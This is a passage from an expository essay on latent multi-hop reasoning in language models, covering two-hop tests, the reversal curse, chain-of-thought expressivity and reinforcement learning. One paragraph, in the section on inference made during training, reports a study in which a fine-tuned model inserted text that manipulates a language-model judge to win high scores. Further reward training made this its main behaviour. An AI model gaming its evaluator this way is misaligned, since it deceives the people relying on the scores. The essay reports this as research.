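|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The six facts | The six facts | The six facts |
| 1 | The diamond is in the bag | The diamond is in the bag, and the closed bag is off the site | Someone has stolen the diamond |
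| 2 | The diamond is in van 7 | The diamond is off the site | Nothing new |
| 3 | The diamond is off the site | Someone has stolen the diamond | Nothing new |
| 4 | Someone has stolen the diamond | Nothing new | Nothing new |

The procedure in the second column joins F1 with F2 and, in the same round, F4 with F5. It still performs four joins, but it finishes in three rounds. Two rounds would not be enough, because a conclusion can draw on at most two premises after one round and four after two, and the conclusion about the theft depends on five. Counting rounds suits a transformer, because a forward pass limits sequential steps more tightly than parallel ones.

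The last column resembles the five-number probe. It reaches the theft in a single step but never produces the conclusion that the diamond is off the site, although that is part of what "stolen" means here. Without a rule that connects a departing van with its contents, the theft would be unreachable even with a budget of four million steps.

All three procedures also pick the right facts immediately. A procedure that tried random pairs from a million facts would almost certainly use up a budget of four before finding anything useful. Only the row for a budget of zero is the same for every procedure. So the claim that the theft is four steps away depends on the choice of procedure, but the claim that the predictor hasn't derived it does not.

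### Who chooses the procedure and the limit

If the procedure is powerful enough, the predictor would know almost anything that follows from its state. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, accept that one can't determine what an agent can conclude from stored information without specifying what reasoning to expect of it. For the vault, one could restrict the procedure to inferences that the predictor makes on other inputs, such as tracking an object inside a bag when somebody is about to open the bag in front of a camera. The result would then describe the predictor's own abilities, whereas the result from an outside program would describe what someone could extract from the predictor.

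The limit has to cover storage as well as time. Discussing whether computers could pass for human in conversation, Aaronson imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. A computer could answer by looking up the reply, but the table would not fit in the observable universe. Similarly, a procedure with a table of every possible night at the vault could report the theft in one step without any inference.

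Stalnaker used the number 1591 to raise a harder problem. Suppose the computing limit lets a person confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but not find the factors unaided. Confirming the product and naming the factors would give the same information, so it is unclear whether the person knows the factors. Stalnaker wanted an account of what people know even when nobody asks them anything, but their ability to answer depends on how much help the question gives.

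Questions about the vault also give different amounts of help. "Did the diamond leave in the grey bag in van 7?" supplies the route, so the predictor only has to check it. "Has someone stolen the diamond?" identifies the object but not the route, and "What went wrong last night?" gives almost no help. Aaronson's families of questions offer a partial solution. One can ask of each object in the vault whether someone has stolen it, using the same wording every time, and require the procedure to be right about all of them. Then the wording doesn't reveal which object is missing, and a procedure that always answers "yes" fails.

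However, one question can belong to several families. Aaronson's example is whether 432,150 is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. This belongs both to the family of questions about large numbers, which are generally hard for a person, and to the family about numbers that end in 0, which are trivial for anyone who notices the 0. Someone still has to decide which family matters and check that the system recognises the question as a member of it.

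Any particular limit may also seem arbitrary. Jago compared the problem to the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which no single grain makes the difference between a heap and a few grains of sand. He concluded that an agent never determinately fails to know a particular trivial consequence of what it knows. Bjerring and Skipper replied with a simple artificial agent that believes $p_1$, "if $p_1$ then $p_2$", "if $p_2$ then $p_3$" and so on, and can apply modus ponens only once. It can reach exactly one new conclusion, $p_2$, which it definitely doesn't believe yet. The vault predictor is an equally definite case, because the story specifies what it has computed.

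That reply shows that the facts about a machine can be precise, but it doesn't justify choosing three steps over four as the limit for knowledge. Often no limit is needed, because one can report the smallest budget at which a given procedure infers the theft, just as one can give the distance to a town without deciding whether it is "near". When a decision requires a limit, the purpose of the decision can help set it. The predictor's computation ends with the forecast, so a limit based on its normal operation would be zero further steps. An owner with a few hours left to stop van 7 could reasonably allow millions of steps.

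## What language models infer within one forward pass

The model's designers fix the number of sequential steps in a forward pass, which limits how much inference a language model can do in one pass. Experiments can measure what the model infers within that limit. An inference is *performed* if the model makes it during the pass, *performable* if the model makes it only with some help, such as room to write out steps, and *absent* if there is no sign that the model can reach the conclusion from what it has stored.

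### The two-hop test

The usual test is a question that takes two facts to answer, such as who the mother of the singer of "Superstition" is. One fact leads from the song to Stevie Wonder, and another leads from Stevie Wonder to his mother, Lula. Researchers call each step a *hop*, and they call Stevie Wonder, who doesn't appear in the question, the *bridge entity*. If $s$ takes a song to its singer and $m$ takes a person to their mother, the answer is $m(s(\text{Superstition}))$. The model has to give the answer without writing anything first.

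Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, explain why a fixed number of layers makes two-hop reasoning hard within one forward pass. Transformers seem to store a fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose a model is asked for the mother of a song's singer, and it looks up singers in layer 20 and mothers in layer 10. By the time it identifies the singer as Stevie Wonder, the pass is already beyond the layer where it could look up his mother. If the model writes "Stevie Wonder" first, the next pass takes in the name at the bottom layer and can look up his mother in layer 10.

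If facts were spread evenly across the layers, two facts would be in the right order half the time. A model would therefore be right about half the time if ordering were the only obstacle, or more often if it stored some facts twice. Three facts would be in the right order one time in six, and four facts one time in 24.

### Right answers without two hops

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without performing either hop. Asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", it may answer "Lula" because it memorised the pair from a training document that mentions both. It may also guess that the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is Yoko Ono, because she is well known as a performer's spouse or because her name often appears near the song's title.

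Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, screened out questions that a model could answer by guessing from part of the wording. For example, they discarded "the spouse of the performer of Imagine is" for any model that still answered "Yoko Ono" to "the spouse of the performer is" or to "the spouse of Imagine is". This screening does not detect when a model has memorised the answer to the full question.

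Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to rule out memorised links in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* One of their questions asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name and "United States" occur together in many documents for unrelated reasons, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model inferred it from her birth year. They excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. Nobody can do this perfectly for such a large training set, so other researchers teach the model invented facts.

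Researchers can also look for the bridge entity inside the model and change it. Suppose a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Replacing its internal representation of Texas with one of California should change the answer to Sacramento if the model used Texas as an intermediate step, but should make no difference if it memorised the link between Dallas and Austin. Balesni and colleagues report that Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who traced two-hop computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, found two-hop circuits and shortcut circuits side by side. Such a model has performed the inference, but might have given the same answer without it.

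### Early evidence from inside the models

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for each hop separately in three LLaMA-2 models, the largest ten times the size of the smallest. They used 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. To test the first hop, they changed a description such as "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'" and checked whether the activations at the end of the description favoured the word "Stevie" more strongly after the change. At the best layer, this happened for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

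For the second hop, they nudged the activations in the direction that favoured "Stevie" more and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Because this compares the model with itself, the test still works if the model is wrong about who the mother is. The answer moved closer for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, so the larger model did no better.

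Both tests succeeded together for at most 46% of prompts in the smallest model, against 25% by chance. Two unrelated tendencies would produce about the same figure, since multiplying the separate success rates gives 0.71 × 0.64 ≈ 0.45. Success rates also varied widely by type of question. The second-hop test succeeded more than 80% of the time in all three models when a prompt described a country by its national anthem and asked for its president. The evidence suggests that these models often performed the first hop but performed the second reliably only for certain kinds of question.

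Biran and colleagues studied questions on which a model answered each hop correctly by itself but got the combination wrong. To read an activation, they copied it into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the activation represents. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, they could read the bridge entity in 46% of these failures, the same share as in the successes. It first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it didn't. The bridge entity also appeared later in the failures in three of the other five models, but slightly earlier in the remaining two.

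If the second hop fails because it starts too late, giving the model more layers should help. Biran and colleagues took an activation from a later layer, inserted it into an earlier layer at the same place in the text, and let the pass continue from there. This "back-patching" corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on where in the text they applied it. They counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers offers several hundred pairs, so luck may account for some of the corrections. Still, the result suggests that many of these models had performed the first hop and could perform the second with the weights they already had.

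*Layer-Order Inversion (2026)* asks whether hops correspond to layers in this way and, if they don't, what other mechanism might explain the failures.

### Facts that a model learns in one direction

Researchers can rule out memorised answers by *fine-tuning* a model, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new texts. In the best-known test of this kind, which concerns an inference from a single premise, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023, *The Reversal Curse*) fine-tuned models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Evans (2023) reported in a talk on the work, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, that the models could then say who Daphne Barrington was but not who had directed the film. They gave her name no more probability than a random name from the same dataset. This held for models from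 330 million to 175 billion parameters, and neither longer training nor different subject matter helped.

When the prompt states that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the same models can immediately name her son. They can therefore draw the inference from a sentence in the prompt, but do not draw it from one they have only stored.

This is hard to explain on the coarse-grained view of content. "Daphne Barrington is the director of the film" and "the director of the film is Daphne Barrington" are true in the same possible worlds, so on that view they express one belief. Yet the model can use the information to answer one question but not the other. Dividing the model's beliefs into fragments doesn't explain this by itself, because the failure involves only one fact. The explanation would also have to say that a fragment guides answers to some questions and not to others.

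The reversal curse comes from how these models train, and other training methods weaken it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse (2023)* found that GLM, a model trained with a different objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%, and that a modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, got large improvements by training on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact. But a model trained this way has already been trained on the reversed sentence, so a correct answer no longer shows that it inferred anything.

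### Facts that a model learns separately

Balesni and colleagues applied the method of invented facts to two-hop questions. They made up 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and rewrote every question and answer in 30 ways so that the models would learn the facts and not just the wording. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the combined question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and its answer, to give the models practice at combining facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the separate facts, and the researchers kept the combined questions for the test.

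The experiment tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the separate facts, and they usually answered the combined questions correctly when they could first write an intermediate step such as "Hay", which spread the inference over several forward passes. When they had to make the inference in a single pass, without written steps, they did no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect gave the right city about the same probability as a city picked at random from the other answers.

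The researchers then tried two fixes. They trained the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into the layers above, so that the model could look them up in order, but accuracy stayed at chance. They also rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity partway through the pass, which it learned to do for the chains it was trained on but not for new ones. A late start therefore can't fully explain the failure.

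Two other arrangements did work. In one, the two facts always appeared in the same training document. In the other, the model was not fine-tuned, and the prompt contained the facts for the chain in question, shuffled with facts for ten other chains. With both facts in the prompt, Llama 3 8B answered some of the combined questions in a single pass, so it sometimes performed the inference.

The same-document result is harder to classify. Balesni and colleagues point out that when "Russ" and "Showing" occur in one document, training can link them directly, and the model may answer without using Hay. Since the documents didn't state where Russ's spouse was born, this link isn't quite a memorised answer, but it needn't involve two hops either.

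A last experiment combined an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked who created her favourite language. The model had already learned about Scala, but no training document could have connected Nadia with its creator. Over 17 sets of such facts, the model got more than 99% of the invented facts right, about 65% of the real ones, and about 20% of the combinations. If it had always combined the facts correctly, it would have scored roughly 65% on the combinations, so it made a little under a third of the inferences it could have made. Some names may have given hints, since Virtanen is a common Finnish surname and one set concerned countries of birth, but a surname doesn't reveal a favourite programming language. The result is good evidence that the model sometimes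 performed a two-hop inference in one pass.

Oddly, models can combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one. Balesni and colleagues suggest an explanation for the failures. A model that learns that Russ's spouse is Hay learns to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning that Hay was born in Showing teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. Nothing in training makes the internal state that produces a name resemble the state that results from reading it, so the model may be unable to use the result of the first hop to start the second. Writing the name down converts it from one form to the other, because the model then reads it as input.

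They don't explain why models succeed with real facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough (2026)* found that models combine facts reliably when the second hop stays within the training distribution but fail when it doesn't, even if they know both facts. This may be related, since a real fact about Scala has probably appeared in many more contexts than a few paraphrases can supply.

### Two, three and four hops in later models

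Stronger models do better with facts they learned in ordinary training. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models without a chain of thought (CoT) on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Each question links largely unrelated facts, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the combination, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Greenblatt also tested adding *filler*, a string of numbers from 1 to 300, after the question.

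| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. Progress wasn't steady, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. Lack of knowledge explains almost none of Opus 4.5's errors, because it got 99.7% of the single hops right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Gemini's figures are less certain because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted any reply that included reasoning as wrong, and estimated a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the scores.

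Every model scored at or near chance on four hops, a steeper fall than accumulating errors would explain. With filler, Gemini got 60% on two hops and 34% on three, close to the 36% expected if each extra join succeeded 60% of the time. At that rate, it should have got about 20% on four. The drop looks more like a model running out of layers, although the four-hop questions also involve somewhat different facts.

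Filler nearly doubled Gemini's score on three-hop questions, even though a longer input adds no sequential steps for another hop. Depth therefore can't have been the only limit. Perhaps the additional tokens give the model more places to look something up.

Greenblatt's addition questions distinguish work a model can do in parallel from work it must do in sequence. Asked to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. The model can recall both numbers at once and then needs only one addition. When Greenblatt asked for the element whose atomic number equals a similar sum, Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3% and Gemini to 36.0%. Opus 4.5 could usually compute the sum, and it could name an element from its number, but it seldom did both in one pass. The tests recorded only answers, so they don't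 show whether Opus 4.5 computed the sum but failed to name the element, or failed to compute the sum too.

Models do far better when they don't have to recall anything. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table of every possible fact for each hop, and repeated the tables and the question several times. The model then answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and four-hop questions more than 75% of the time.

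This test is the closest of these to the vault, because the predictor doesn't need to retrieve its six facts from its weights. Opus 4.5's result suggests that a model can follow a chain of four joins in one forward pass, at least when each join only requires matching an entry in a table. But Greenblatt asked the model for the end of the chain, whereas the predictor can make all its forecasts without knowing the end of its chain.

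### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes well beyond these figures. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that it scored 100% on a benchmark of 1,000 "n-hop lookup" questions, with chains of up to ten hops, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. The benchmark's name suggests that the model looks up the facts in its prompt, in which case the result measures how well it combines facts rather than how well it recalls them.

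In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani also tested recall, using 24 handwritten prompts. Astra did at least as well as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on every prompt. A series of four prompts asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of an inventor after whom a city's airport is named. The four differ only in how they identify the city.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
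|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The last two questions differ by a single fact, that Einstein was born in Ulm, which any large language model knows. Adding this step cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%. Such a drop would be expected if the chain had reached the limit of what fits into one forward pass, though the 20% is based on only 20 attempts. Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five hops when some of the facts are rare, and Sol's at two or three. A correct answer doesn't prove that Astra took every step, but Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them before.

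Subramani suspects that Astra's reported looped design is responsible, because repeating layers gives a model another chance to retrieve facts from the early layers. Biran and colleagues did something similar by hand when they put late activations back into early layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes looping as a remedy because it aligns representations across layers.

Others doubt that looping explains so much. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited its use of looping in Astra. In *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, Raschka observes that repeated layers add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, so a larger model would have the same effect. Subramani reports that OpenAI credits the model's greater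 intelligence, but objects that this doesn't identify a mechanism. Comparing two models that differ only in whether they loop would do much to settle the question.

Inference can be measured by the time people need for the same tasks, as well as by hops. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and others, estimates how long people need for tasks that a model gets right half the time without written reasoning. This time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and the figure for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Some of the benchmarks test recall, so this isn't purely a measure of reasoning.

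A follow-up with Astra put it between eight minutes and an hour. Astra had scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to estimate an upper limit. To get one, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed Astra would fail all of them. Without that assumption, their best estimate was two and a half hours.

### Inference made during training

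A model may also combine facts before anyone asks it a question. Evans distinguishes two ways a model could answer a question whose premises it saw in separate training documents. It could retrieve the premises and combine them during the forward pass, or it could have combined them during training and retrieve only the conclusion. A model is unlikely to retrieve a hundred premises one after another in a single pass, so if it could answer a question that depended on a hundred, it would probably have combined many of them during training.

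Evans's group tested this with invented chatbots. Some documents stated that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and others that Pangolin replies in German. The researchers gave the model an ordinary question in English and asked for Latent AI's response. A model that had combined the two facts would reply in German. The model failed completely at first, and succeeded only after the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite each fact in 300 ways, for example as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin".

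After that, models did nearly as well with one premise as when the fact was in the prompt. With two premises they did much worse, though still better than chance, and larger models were not clearly better. So the models sometimes made the inference, but the experiment doesn't show whether they made it during training or when they answered.

Evans suggests training one model on "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A implies C", and another on only the first two, to test whether the second model derives "A implies C" during training. If it does, its behaviour and internal representations on that point should resemble those of the first.

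The group also tested whether an implanted fact affects a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned a Llama model on documents stating, without demonstrations, that inserting text that manipulates the judge earns a high score when the judge is a language model. Asked to write a film review that a language model would score, the fine-tuned model tried the trick 4% of the time, while a model without the fine-tuning never did. The fine-tuned model also never tried it when the prompt said a human would judge the review. The model had applied the fact in a new situation, and only where it was relevant, but it did so rarely. Further training that rewarded high scores soon made the trick the model's main behaviour.

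Editing a stored premise is another way to test when the inference takes place, because a conclusion the model has stored separately should survive the edit. The Eiffel Tower edit described earlier spread to facts that depend on the edited one, but Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which edits to single facts did not. These failures may mean that models store many conclusions instead of deriving them, or only that the edit changed how the model answers one question without changing the underlying fact.

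## What extended reasoning adds, and whether the answer was known before it

A language model's weights stay the same while it writes out intermediate steps. Unless it looks something up, it reaches any new conclusion by further computation on what it already had. This is a reason to say that it knew the answer all along, but how strong a reason depends on what the written steps did.

### What a fixed network gains by writing

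Suppose a coin lies under the first of five cups in a row, and someone swaps the cups two at a time: positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 2 and 5, 1 and 5, and 1 and 4. The coin moves to position 3, then to 2, stays there for one swap, and then moves to 5, 1 and 4. Tracking the coin is easy for anyone who writes down its position after each swap, because each step needs only the last position and the next swap. The same step can be repeated for a list of any length.

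Without writing out intermediate steps, a network has to combine swaps in parallel. One layer could merge each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement of the cups, the next could merge pairs of rearrangements, and so on. This takes 3 layers for six swaps, 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million, so a network with a fixed number of layers runs out of layers if the list is long enough. Some versions of the puzzle have a shortcut. With two cups, the coin's position depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, but nobody knows a similar shortcut for five cups.

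Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's abilities on an input of length $n$ grow with the number of steps it writes.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Little or nothing more |
| About $n$ | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the cup puzzle |
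| About $n^2$ | Also whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by circuits with fixed depth, polynomial size, and gates that can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that these circuits are suited to modelling transformers because both compute in a fixed number of highly parallel steps.

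Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether $\log n$ steps add anything. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that they don't, at least when the model writes with a fixed set of symbols. With two symbols and an input of length 1,024, ten written steps allow only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different texts. A circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one that the transformer would have written. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there would be $10^{50}$ texts. The number of texts still grows polynomially with input length, but $10^{50}$ is far too many for any real network to try, so ten written steps can be very useful in practice.

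Merrill and Sabharwal's general result bounds the power of written steps from both sides. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the problems that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written steps, and $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ those that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. Then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2),$$

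where the tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. The left side holds because each written token can carry out one step of the machine. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a similar result for circuits, that $T$ written steps are enough for any problem that a circuit of size $T$ can solve. In its experiments, writing greatly improved accuracy at composing permutations, which is the cup puzzle in general form, and it helped most when the model had few layers. Small differences in length can matter too, since *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) finds that slightly more steps let transformers solve strictly more problems.

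According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), blank tokens let a transformer do more computation in parallel and repeated layers let it do more in sequence, but under standard conjectures neither adds as much as written steps. Consistent with the claim about blank tokens, Greenblatt found that a string of filler numbers improved accuracy on multi-hop questions.

All these results describe what a transformer could compute with the best possible weights, which training may not find. Merrill and Sabharwal proved their positive results for a slightly modified transformer with idealised attention. The results concern problems whose size grows, so they don't imply that a network needs written steps for the four joins in the vault.

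### The assumptions behind the limits

The claim that a transformer can't solve the cup puzzle without written steps depends on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. NC¹ contains the five-cup puzzle, and its circuits are allowed to get deeper as the input gets longer. The corresponding claim about one-way streets depends on a similar assumption about a class called NL. The proofs of what written steps make possible don't need any unproved assumption about complexity.

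Nobody has proved or disproved these assumptions. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) describes the separation of TC⁰ from NC¹ as a widely believed conjecture, and *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) lists the kind of proof that proving this would need among the central open problems. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture P ≠ NP, but the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

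The fact that a conjecture is widely believed is now weaker evidence for it than it used to be. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two companies also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had relied on. Merrill and Sabharwal's results don't depend on that hypothesis.

One of their limits does look different now. They showed that transformers with about $n$ written steps can't recognise every context-free language unless an algorithm can do so in roughly $n^2$ time. Context-free languages are those that a certain simple kind of grammar can define, such as correctly nested brackets. The fastest known algorithm takes about as long as multiplying two matrices, and in 2023 matrix multiplication might still have turned out to take roughly $n^2$ steps. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI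 has since proved that the exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This algorithm therefore can't reach $n^2$, though a different one might.

### Retrieving, deriving, searching and looking things up

Extended reasoning can do four different things. A model may use its written steps to *retrieve* a stored fact, such as where Oasis played their first show. It can *derive* an answer from a list it was given, such as where a coin is after a thousand swaps. It can *search*, for example by testing one prime after another to find the factors of 1591. To answer a question about tomorrow's weather, it has to *take in new information* through a tool such as web search.

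Retrieval, derivation and search draw only on what the model already had in its weights and its prompt. If a model reads an answer on a web page, being able to state it afterward is no evidence that the model knew it before. Not every tool adds information in this way. A program that multiplies two numbers returns only what the numbers already determined, so running it is closer to derivation.

In Audi's terms, a model that retrieves a fact, however slowly, already had a dispositional belief in it, whereas a model that derives the fact had at most a disposition to believe it. The invented two-hop chains clearly required derivation, because the models had learned only the separate facts.

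### Facts that a model stores but hardly ever states

A model can favour the right answer internally and still almost never give it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) measures this by pairing correct answers to a question with incorrect ones and counting how often a score ranks the correct one higher. The score can be the model's probability of writing the answer, or it can come from a probe that reads the model's activations while it processes the question and a proposed answer. If the probe ranks answers better than the model's output probabilities do, the difference is *hidden knowledge*.

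Suppose a question has one correct answer and four plausible wrong ones. If the model's output probabilities rank the correct answer above only one of the four, the external score is 0.25. If the probe ranks it above all four, the internal score is 1. Gekhman and colleagues found cases in which the internal ranking was right but the model hardly ever produced the answer.

This is like a person who can't recall an actor's name but recognises it at once in a list. It also raises the problem Stalnaker found with 1591, because a proposed answer gives the model help that the bare question doesn't. A probe might also compute the ranking instead of reading it, as the five-number probe did with the theft. That seems less likely for a fact such as a person's birthplace, which doesn't follow from a few other facts.

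If a fact is stored but hard to reach, written reasoning should help even when there is nothing to derive. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (2026) tested this by separating facts that a model had encoded from facts it hadn't. In models optimised for thinking, written reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts but only 5–15% of the others. The paper considers three explanations: reasoning could make the answers more varied, so that one of several attempts is more likely to be right; it could let the model infer the fact from others; or it could help the model find the stored fact. The paper favours the third because the questions needed only one fact. The large difference between encoded and other facts supports this, though some successes may have been inferences or lucky guesses.

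*Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two ways in which reasoning helps with such questions. Extra tokens, whatever their content, let the model do more hidden computation, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. Writing down facts can also cause errors, because a model that invents some of them is more likely to give a wrong final answer.

Extended reasoning can also make it hard to tell whether a model remembered an answer or inferred it. In the Oasis example, a model might write that the band came from Manchester and then name a famous Manchester club. Mentioning the city may have helped the model recall the venue, or the model may have guessed the venue from the city. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the band came from Leeds and seeing whether it names a club there instead.

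A model that fails to recall a fact after one attempt at reasoning may still have stored it. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of general-knowledge questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. It concludes that the models don't use their best reasoning for recall by default, and that further training can improve how they reason when recalling facts.

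### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Searching works well when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Fortnow's example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) is a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer does almost instantly. Nobody knows a significantly faster way to find such a group than trying every possible group of 300.

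A model can search by making many attempts at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that is correct 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one correct answer in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500.

This affects how to interpret *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, now a standard way to train models to reason. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after such training. The trained models did better when allowed one or a few attempts at each problem, but the original "base"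 models solved more problems when allowed many.

For example, suppose a base model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems, and training raises this to 60% on eight of them but lowers it to zero on the other two. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves an average of 0.1 problems and the trained model 4.8. With 500 attempts per problem, the base model solves almost all ten and the trained model solves eight.

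Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning already lay within what the base models could produce. On this view, the training mostly makes existing answers more likely. By contrast, they found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output, can add new patterns of reasoning.

A base model could also succeed by luck given enough attempts. A thousand random guesses at a whole number from 0 to 999 would include the right one 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues partly addressed this objection by not only counting right answers but also analysing how likely the base models were to produce the trained models' reasoning.

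It is harder to say when a piece of reasoning is within a model's reach. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so it could write almost any proof. If the base model would write a given solution once in 200 attempts, training has made an existing answer more common, but if it would take $10^{30}$ attempts, training has added an ability by any practical standard. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many attempts, and so how large an inference budget, to allow.

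*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that introduces problems in a planned order. This might work partly because a model gets no reward from problems it never solves, but practice on easier problems could help it solve harder ones.

A model does not necessarily know an answer that it produces once in 200 attempts. Pass@$k$ counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts is correct, but someone else has to identify the correct one. If a model answers "stolen" once and "not stolen" 199 times, the owner of a vault has little reason to believe that anything was stolen. A model that can also check its attempts can discard the wrong ones and give a single answer.

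### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the result, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026).

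The conjecture concerns maps that turn several numbers into several others using polynomials. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant indicates whether such a map can be reversed near a given point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the map that refutes it. With $u = 1 + xy$, it is

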